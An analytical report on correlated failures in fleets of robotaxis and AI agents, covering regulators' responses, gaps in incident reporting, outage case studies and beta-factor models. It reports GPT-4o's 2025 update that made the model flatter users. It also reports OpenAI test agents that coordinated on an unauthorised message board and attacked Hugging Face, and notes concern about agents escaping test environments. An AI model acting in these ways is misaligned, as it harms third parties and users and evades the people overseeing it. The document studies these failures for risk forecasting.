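Robotaxi companies need permits, which gives regulators a quick way to act. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan. A few weeks later China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The suspension prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or entering more cities.

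The United States has no federal safety law for driverless cars. Gioino describes a stoppage in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left Waymo robotaxis blocking roads. The stoppage led to a local hearing and a software update, but no federal rule.

California acted more forcefully on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways. It did so because three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the closure incident caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

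Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in 2026. Three cars are too few for an operator-level event, which requires at least 100 agents, but the response restricted a whole fleet. A forecast of losses should therefore include the revenue an operator loses while a regulator keeps its agents off the road, which could exceed the cost of the original fault.

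### Where companies would have to report a fleet failure

AI laws also require incident reports, but most stoppages would not trigger them. The EU's AI Act requires reports of any "serious incident", which means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If agents at several power companies stopped for three hours and restarted without lasting damage, the disruption would probably not count as irreversible.

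The EU's AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report to the EU's AI Office since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start reporting to national authorities on 2 August 2026. But the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

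California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have done something specific, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A faulty update that stopped agents at thousands of companies and cost them $5 billion in sales would not meet this definition.

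Older rules for particular industries would often apply first, because they cover a failed system whether or not it contains AI.

| Fleet failure | What it counts as | Who must report to whom | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stop at an EU bank and seriously disrupt its services | Major technology incident under DORA | The bank to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of discovery |
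| Agents stop at a US bank and seriously disrupt its services | Computer-security incident | The bank to its federal banking regulator | 36 hours after deciding that it qualifies |
| Agents disrupt a US stock exchange's trading system | Systems disruption under Regulation SCI | The exchange to the SEC | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours |
| A leading general-purpose model causes irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure in the EU | Serious incident under the AI Act | The developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 days under the EU's voluntary code |
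| A leading model carries out a cyberattack without oversight and destroys over $1 billion in property | Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| Coding agents stop at 1,000 unregulated US companies | Usually nothing | Nobody | None |

The last row is a serious gap because it describes one of the most likely events involving multiple organisations. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. Insurers also need such data to set prices. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, so claims records may also miss many agent failures.

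### How long the responses took

The delays below run from the failure to the date the response took effect or, for the first circuit breakers, the date they were approved.

| Failure | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, January 1990 | FCC outage reports | 27 months |
| AT&T in New York, September 1991 | The same FCC rule | Under 7 months |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Circuit breakers for individual shares | 5 weeks |
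| Flash crash, May 2010 | Price bands | 35 months |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Regulation SCI | 39 months |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Outage reports to Canada's telecoms regulator | 8 months |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No new US statute | More than 28 months so far |
| Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, March 2026 | Suspension of new permits | A few weeks |
| Waymo on California freeways, autumn 2026 | Freeway ban | Probably days or weeks |

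The measured delay can vary greatly with the starting point, as the two AT&T rows show. The delay before Regulation SCI is even harder to measure because the SEC attributed the rule to many failures at exchanges, the limits of its voluntary programme and the growing complexity of markets. Knight's loss was only one of the events that preceded the rule.

### Do rules follow visible disruption more than financial loss?

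The New York telephone failure and the robotaxi cases both support the idea that visible disruption matters more. The telephone failure stranded tens of thousands of travellers, and the FCC proposed a rule eight days later, although it must already have been working on the rule. The Wuhan stoppage and Waymo's freeway incidents cost very little compared with the CrowdStrike failure, but regulators restricted the robotaxi companies within weeks.

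The CrowdStrike failure is the strongest evidence against the idea that more visible failures are more likely to lead to regulation. Few software failures have been more visible. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, yet Congress apparently passed no law in response. A smaller failure stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for three and a half hours on 8 July 2015. *NYSE Outage Aftermath Barely Registers* (Flanagan, 2015) reported that interest had faded within two weeks. Knight's failure caused a large loss at one firm and much less public disruption, yet it helped build support for Regulation SCI.

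Regulators' existing legal powers explain the delays better than how visible a failure was or how much damage it did. The SEC could approve circuit breakers quickly because it already regulated the exchanges, and California could change a permit that Waymo needed. No American regulator had similar control over security software. This explanation is also uncertain, because there are so few cases and because a list that starts from well-known rules will omit many failures that regulators ignored. Still, it suggests that a failure of robotaxis would bring restrictions within weeks, while a failure of coding agents might bring none for years.

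### Do the rules reduce later failures?

The best evidence that regulators' measures work comes from trading. The SEC's 2019 order cites studies in which price bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings and the number of events that led exchanges to cancel many trades. When a share's price reaches the edge of its band, it moves away within five seconds more than 90% of the time. But another study found more pauses and cancelled trades among some less traded securities, possibly because of an early flaw in how the system set its reference prices. The volatile session of 24 August 2015 exposed further problems, and the exchanges changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

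Outage reports could plausibly have helped telephone networks, because carriers described the root cause of each outage and other carriers could then look for the same weakness in their own networks. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996) thought this rapid sharing was probably the most useful service of the industry committee that monitored outages. By 2004 the industry had compiled more than 700 recommended practices, and the Department of Homeland Security credited outage data with helping to bring about "vast improvements" in reliability.

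The counts do not show such an improvement. GAO found 43 outages above the original threshold between April and September 1991, and companies reported 54 in the same months of 1992, just after the duty began. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. At the lower threshold of 30,000 customers, GAO's figures give 141 outages a year for 1990 and 1991, whereas the FCC put the number at about 200 in 2004. According to the counts for long-distance carriers quoted in Shields's *FCC outage reports*, AT&T, MCI and Sprint together had 38 reported outages in 1993 and 41 in 1996.

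These figures do not prove that the rule failed, because the network grew and the FCC required companies to report new kinds of outage. Reliability per customer could have improved while the total number of outages rose. But even a fall in outages would be hard to credit to a rule, because governments tend to act after an unusually bad period, and failures would probably become less common afterwards anyway.

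Rules can also exist without preventing the failure they target. The SEC already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders when Knight failed in 2012, and fined the firm $12 million the next year for breaking that rule. According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Fined $14 Million by SEC for Reg SCI Violations*, the New York Stock Exchange and two sister exchanges later paid $14 million to settle charges over outages and other system problems, including the first charges brought under Regulation SCI.

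The existence of DORA, the AI Act or SB 53 therefore gives a forecaster little reason to lower the base rate. Better data could change that, but only if researchers can see it. The FCC has treated its outage reports as confidential since 2004, on the grounds that they could help terrorists find weak points, so outsiders can no longer use them to check whether the telephone rule works.

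## Fleet-wide failures that AI agents have already had

Some of the failures a forecaster might want to predict have already happened. Waymo and Baidu have probably each had an operator-level event, in which at least 100 agents failed together. Outages at model providers have almost certainly disrupted enough organisations to count as multi-organisation events, but no billion-dollar event is on record.

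### Cruise loses contact with its cars

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was testing driverless cars in San Francisco when it lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on the evening of 18 May 2022, while the cars sat in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the passengers, according to internal documents described in Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). They also lost the system that lets remote operators steer a stopped car to the roadside. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars had been able to move over by themselves.

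On 28 June, nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with a company server over a 90-minute period and stopped. Up to 20 of them jammed part of the city's downtown. Cruise never publicly explained why the connection failed. In May, an anonymous employee had told the state regulator that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes needed a tow truck to recover them. The June outage seems to have caused inconvenience but no injuries.

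The June stoppage involved fewer than 100 agents, and the May one probably did too, although the size of the fleet that evening is unclear. A later connectivity failure immobilised at least 10 Cruise cars, according to the OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Cause Traffic Chaos in San Francisco After Connectivity Failure* (2023). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had ridden in Cruise's cars, told Wired that "scaling is what kills you", and the same faults in a fleet several times larger would have passed the 100-agent threshold.

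### Waymo's overloaded remote staff

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait at the junction until they get an answer.

This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the trouble started at about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed and some cars stayed where they were, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most of the area.

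A small shortage of staff can create a long queue. If cars sent 30 requests a minute and staff could answer 25, 150 cars would be waiting after half an hour. The queue can also be harder to clear than its length suggests. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as independent would not identify which cars to free first.

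Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the requests had worked in smaller power cuts and that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests were harmless in the small fleet, but they made the larger one dependent on a single group of people.

At a hearing in January, Waymo refused to disclose how many stops there had been, claiming confidentiality. Three weeks later it reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., among 829 cars that spent some time in the blackout area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreported these stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, when there were only 829 cars. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

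The operator-level threshold counts cars, so the number of stops has to be converted. If *n* stops fall at random among 829 cars, the expected number of cars that stop at least once is

829 × (1 − e^(−*n*/829)).

If the 1,593 stops were spread randomly across the fleet, they would involve about 700 cars, and 107 stops (7%) would be enough to involve 100 cars. The stops were probably not spread randomly and did not all happen at once, but the backlog very probably held up at least 100 cars during the evening. The power cut came from outside Waymo, but the case meets the inclusion rule because the overloaded service was Waymo's own and all the cars shared it.

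In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but in at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve it. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo still declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

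Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to send a query about each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes a bottleneck but creates another shared input, because a mistaken message could reach every car. It also addresses only one kind of emergency. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, flooded streets trapped several more cars, and Waymo paused its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Both incidents appear to have been smaller than the December incident.

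### Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of Wuhan's roads on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers could open the doors but were afraid to step into fast traffic. One passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

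Police blamed a "system failure", and an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also says the link between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely to have failed than the driving software. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days after the outage, gives the same explanation and adds that losing the link triggered a "minimum risk" rule that made each car stop where it was.

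This outage probably counts as an operator-level event, though the reported numbers of stopped cars are close to the threshold. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Ifeng puts the number at about 80 to 100. The officer's figure is better evidence because it comes from someone involved in the response, but Baidu has not published a number.

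Police reported no injuries. Futurism, citing Wired, links at least three crashes to the stoppage, including one in which a driver hit a stationary robotaxi after the car in front swerved around it. Baidu offered the delayed passenger a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

The loss of service was the longer-lasting effect. Early accounts conflict. Customer service told Wang that operations had resumed, but Ifeng reports that customer service confirmed a citywide suspension on 1 April. The suspension is better supported, because most of the cars were still parked under covers in July. Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan at the start of August.

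Ride counts give a rough upper limit on the lost revenue. Baidu (2026) reported a peak of 350,000 rides a week in March and more than 22 million rides in total by April. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives a total of just over 23 million in mid-August. At the March peak rate, four months would have added about 6 million rides, but the totals suggest an increase of only about one million. Even if Baidu had lost all 6 million rides, at a generous $10 each, the loss would be $60 million, or 6% of the billion-dollar threshold. Some of the shortfall came from the pause in new permits rather than directly from the fault.

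Baidu has not explained what broke, how long the fault lasted or why it affected only some of the cars. Wuhan had more than 1,000 of the company's cars by late 2024, according to Caixin. In its second-quarter results (2026), Baidu praises Apollo Go's "outstanding safety record" but does not mention Wuhan or say how many rides the service provided that quarter.

### A safe response for one car

Cruise, Waymo and Baidu all had cars that could drive themselves but relied on a remote service when something went wrong. Cruise's and Baidu's cars apparently lost their connection to the service, while Waymo's stayed connected but the service had too few people to help them. In each case, many cars stopped and waited in the road.

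Stopping is often reasonable for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but dozens of cars stopping at once can block ambulances and the staff sent to move the cars. A fallback that makes each agent safer can therefore make the fleet more dangerous, and tests on single cars would not reveal this. According to Ifeng, a draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 requires cars to use their own systems to handle a lost connection. That would help with a fault like the one in Wuhan if the cars could still pull over safely.

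Retries by software agents can cause a similar problem. Repeating a failed request makes sense for one program, but thousands of programs doing so at once can slow a recovery, as the flood of logins did at Cloudflare. OpenAI (2026) noted that retries temporarily increased traffic during an outage on 12 February, after a routine deployment removed a configuration that servers needed to route requests. Successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had trouble creating tasks. The outage lasted 20 minutes, which is too short to count as a multi-organisation event.

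### Ookla's count of AI outages

Model providers have had many longer outages, but their frequency is hard to measure. Ookla examined US user reports to Downdetector about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud providers over the 471 days from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It defined a "high-signal disruption day" as one on which reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median.

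The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two. The three services other than Claude had at most six disruption days in early 2025 and 12 in early 2026, so their total at least doubled. The more than eightfold rise across all four services therefore doesn't show that AI services in general became that much less reliable.

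Claude's disruption count partly reflects its growth. Downdetector received almost no reports about Claude in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, those quiet months lowered it. If the median were 100 reports a day, for example, any day with more than 1,000 would count as a disruption. Claude was averaging 2,830 a day by March 2026, so even a fairly ordinary day could have counted. ChatGPT already had a large audience in early 2025, so it needed a much bigger spike in reports to register a disruption.

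Anthropic reported that Claude's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) converts this to roughly 20 hours of disruption and calls it substandard for business use.

User reports on sites like Downdetector are good at showing when many people noticed a problem and whether it was unusual for that service. They are much worse at measuring agent failures, because agents don't file them. If a company's coding agents stop at 3 a.m., there may be no report. Reports also don't show whether a user has one agent or a thousand, or whether anyone lost money. Agents' wrong actions may go unreported because the service still seems to work.

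User reports also don't show where the fault was. A task can stall because of the model provider's login or routing system, a cloud host, or the network in between. One cloud failure can also add disruption days for several AI services, so Ookla's 51 days are not 51 separate faults.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all had outages on the morning of 3 September. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for the three to fail at once. The companies gave different explanations:

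| Company | What failed | Time (UTC) | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's website, API and coding agent | 13:26–16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43–15:17, then a further period | Routing error for the first period |
| SpaceXAI | Grok's apps and APIs | About 3.5 hours for some services | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the causes and most of the times, and Notebookcheck gives the start time of Anthropic's outage. US user reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. But Claude's outage lasted five times as long as ChatGPT's first one, which is another reason not to judge agent failures by the number of complaints.

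Users made about 500 reports of problems with Gemini, but Google did not announce an outage. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists Gemini among the services whose companies had confirmed a disruption. Anyone counting failures from such databases would need to check the entries.

Anthropic's outage alone almost certainly qualifies as a multi-organisation event. It lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes and affected several models, in both the API and the coding agent that companies use. The remaining doubt is how many requests failed, because Anthropic described error rates as "elevated" and some agents may have succeeded by retrying.

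It is still unclear whether the three outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were relying on the Memphis site. If Anthropic or OpenAI was one of them, a single failure could have hit two competitors. Xinhua found no public confirmation of this.

A rough calculation shows how surprising a coincidence would be. OpenAI reports 99.64% availability for ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck. Combine that with 99.05% for Claude and assume 99% for Grok. If outages were independent and equally likely at any hour, all three services would be down together for

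0.0036 × 0.0095 × 0.01 × 525,600 = 0.18 minutes a year.

An overlap of 34 minutes, the length of ChatGPT's first outage, would then occur about once every 190 years. But outages are more likely when engineers are making changes and many people are working. If all outages fell within the same 40 hours of each week, the overlap would occur about once every 11 years.

Three unrelated outages at once therefore seem unlikely but not implausible. If even two of them were linked, the overlap would be much less surprising. For example, if the Memphis failure also took down Claude, ChatGPT's outage would only have to overlap with one other failure, which should happen by chance every year or two. People switching from Claude to ChatGPT could also have increased OpenAI's load, although OpenAI blamed a routing error. The companies could show whether the outages were linked by publishing where the failed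 requests were running.

### What stopped agents cost their users

No one has published an estimate of the direct losses from an AI agent outage, and the little evidence available suggests that many users coped. During an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa told staff and students that it had "not observed direct impacts to campus users" and advised them to use other tools for critical tasks. But the notice went out before anyone could have counted the losses, and a university's experience is a poor guide to how an outage would affect a company that has replaced its support staff with agents.

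The Microsoft outage of November 2026 is a better guide to the likely pattern. Companies that lost email switched to other channels, and a programmer whose coding agent stops can similarly do something else for three hours. Luke Kehoe, the analyst behind Ookla's study, expects the damage to grow as AI moves from short chats to long tasks inside business processes. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records could leave them in a state that takes longer to fix than the outage lasted.

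Anthropic's outage on 3 September would have caused $1 billion in losses only if it had cost users about $350 million an hour, or an average of $35,000 an hour for each of 10,000 organisations. Losses that large seem unlikely while people can still do most of the agents' work. But the September outages showed that the usual precaution of planning to switch providers can fail, because Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had problems at the same time.

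### Model changes that reached every user

A provider can also change how a model behaves for all its users at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users excessively. It praised bad ideas and agreed with users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward weakened the effect of an existing reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it. The staged rollout did little to prevent the failure because the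 users in the trial liked the flattery.

Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT at the time, but mostly to get answers rather than to carry out tasks. The case therefore shows how a wrong action could spread through an agent fleet, but it is not clearly an agent failure itself.

Anthropic's problems later that year did affect agents. In September 2025 the company published a post-mortem on three bugs that had worsened Claude's answers since August. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, but a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic increased that to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or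 produced obvious errors in code.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests missed the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. By comparison, Cloudflare's automated test detected the company's 2025 outage within minutes.

If a worse answer counts as a disruption, the misrouted requests probably make this a multi-organisation event, since so many Claude Code users encountered the bug and it lasted about a month. Nobody knows how many faulty edits Claude Code made because of the bugs, or how many of those edits programmers caught before using the code.

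A forecaster also needs a rule for separating faults from normal updates, because every new model changes the answers of agents that use it. One workable rule is to count a change only if the provider later withdraws it or admits it was a mistake. This rule would miss changes that harm a few customers while most are happy with them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR that Willison summarises. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the report.

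The number of agents alone easily makes this an operator-level event. One operator's agents took a harmful action together, and the victim was a real company. The argument against counting it is that OpenAI was evaluating the agents and had not deployed them to do work for anyone. Developers put agents under unusual pressure in tests, so the failure rate in evaluations could be a poor predictor of the rate in ordinary use.

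Whether "one fault" caused the attack is also debatable. In the CrowdStrike failure, each machine would have crashed even if it had been the only one with the bad file. OpenAI's agents shared information and influenced one another's actions, which is closer to the AT&T failure of 1990, in which each recovering switch could make its neighbours fail. Weak isolation between the agents could count as the shared fault, but it better explains how they cooperated than why they attacked.

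It makes sense to leave the incident out of the base rate for deployed agents and treat it as evidence about how future failures could spread. Agents that can communicate could fail together because one persuades another. Many forecasts would miss this because they would assume that agents fail together when they share a flaw or a service. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, so the boundary between testing and deployment may become less useful.

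### Which thresholds the failures met

The robotaxi stoppages cost far less than $1 billion. Waymo said it provided tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California, and losing even 50,000 trips at $20 each would cost $1 million. Baidu's loss was at most about $60 million. The cost of the outages at model providers is less certain because nobody has published a loss, but there is no evidence that any of them caused damage on the scale of $1 billion. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 does not count, regardless of its cost, because the fault was not in an agent fleet.

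The operator-level threshold applies separately to each customer of a model provider. A three-hour outage at Anthropic would meet it if at least one company had 100 agents running on Claude, which is very likely.

| Failure | Agents affected | Duration | Operator-level | Multi-organisation | Billion-dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 18 May 2022 | Whole fleet, size unclear | 20 minutes | Probably not | No | No |
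| Cruise, 28 June 2022 | Nearly 60 cars | 90 minutes | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Mostly chatbot users | Several days | Unclear | Unclear | No evidence |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests, August–September 2025 | About 30% of active Claude Code users | About a month | Probably | Probably | No evidence |
| Waymo, 20 December 2025 | Up to 829 cars | Several hours | Very probably | No | No |
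| OpenAI, 12 February 2026 | Some Codex tasks | 20 minutes | Probably | No | No evidence |
| Baidu in Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | About 80 to 100 cars, or more | Up to 2 hours for passengers; about 4 months without service | Probably | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 | Several days | Yes by number, but under evaluation | No | No evidence |
| Anthropic, 3 September 2026 | Unknown number using Claude | 2 hours 50 minutes | Very probably | Almost certainly | No evidence |

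## How strongly agents built on the same model fail together

The average failure rate of a fleet does not show how bad its worst day could be. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail per day, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) = 3.2.

Almost every day would have between 1 and 20 failures. The company would practically never see 100, the number needed for an operator-level event.

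Now suppose every failure has a cause that all the agents share. No agents fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is still 10 failures per day, but the company now has an operator-level event about every three years. Real fleets are somewhere between these extremes.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem. A reactor has several copies of important pumps and valves so that it can survive the loss of one, but a design flaw or a maintenance mistake can disable all of them together. The beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes to Fleming, divides each component's failures into independent ones and ones whose cause hits the whole group. The common-cause share, or beta, is

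β = common-cause failure rate / total failure rate.

The model is old but still widely used. It is the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes it in a handbook. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, by Rowlands and El-Shanawany, describes it as the normal approach for Britain's gas-cooled reactors.

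Suppose each company's agent deployment has two faults a year. If beta is 1%, a fault that hits every deployment on the same AI model occurs 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. If beta is 10%, it occurs once every five years. The expected time to the first shared failure is therefore as uncertain as beta.

A few years without a shared failure would not be enough to tell whether beta is 10% or 1%. A five-year period has no shared failure 37% of the time if beta is 10%, and 90% of the time if it is 1%.

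The model's main weakness is that it assumes a shared cause disables either all of the copies or none, although many real faults disable only some. More detailed methods, such as the alpha-factor model, estimate how often two, three or more components fail together. They need far more data. Rowlands and El-Shanawany point out that engineers can take alpha factors for some reactor components from international databases, but no such database exists for agents.

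### Nobody has measured beta for deployed agents

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the beta-factor model to three language models that vote on an answer. They tried values of beta from 0 to 1 and left measuring it to future work. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treated a shared model as a risk that adding agents to a fleet does not reduce. They called their numbers illustrative and described calibration to real deployments as the central open problem.

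The nearest thing to an estimate is 0.46, from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which concerns AI systems that check other AI systems. It starts from a finding that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges, the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, that correlation corresponds to a beta of about 0.46. This beta is probably too high for agents that work on different tasks, because the judges were all assessing the same material.

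Beta probably needs separate values for stoppages and wrong actions. Anthropic's API was unavailable about 0.95% of the time in early 2026. If all other causes together stopped a typical Claude agent for equally long, half of its downtime would come from a cause it shared with other Claude agents. Some outages stop only some requests, but beta for stoppages could still easily exceed 10%. Most wrong actions depend on the details of one task, so their beta could be below 1%.

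### Programs from different authors fail together

Agents built on the same model share its flaws, but it is less obvious that systems written by different people should fail together. The classic test of this predates language models.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs.

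Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students assumed comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers had not prevented them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how people develop software would do little to reduce such faults.

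Based on the failure counts, about 20% of individual program failures happened when at least one other program also failed. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so the strict common-cause share, which counts only failures of every program at once, was zero. Estimating beta for agents therefore requires deciding how many agents must fail together for a failure to count as shared.

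Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected by chance.

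In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different coding agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained them.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. On average, 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to 72% for unusual inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. This is worrying for agents because unusual conditions are when people most need a second system to work.

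### Language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

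A shared developer explained little of the agreement between models. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about seven percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and two points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against mistakes of this kind.

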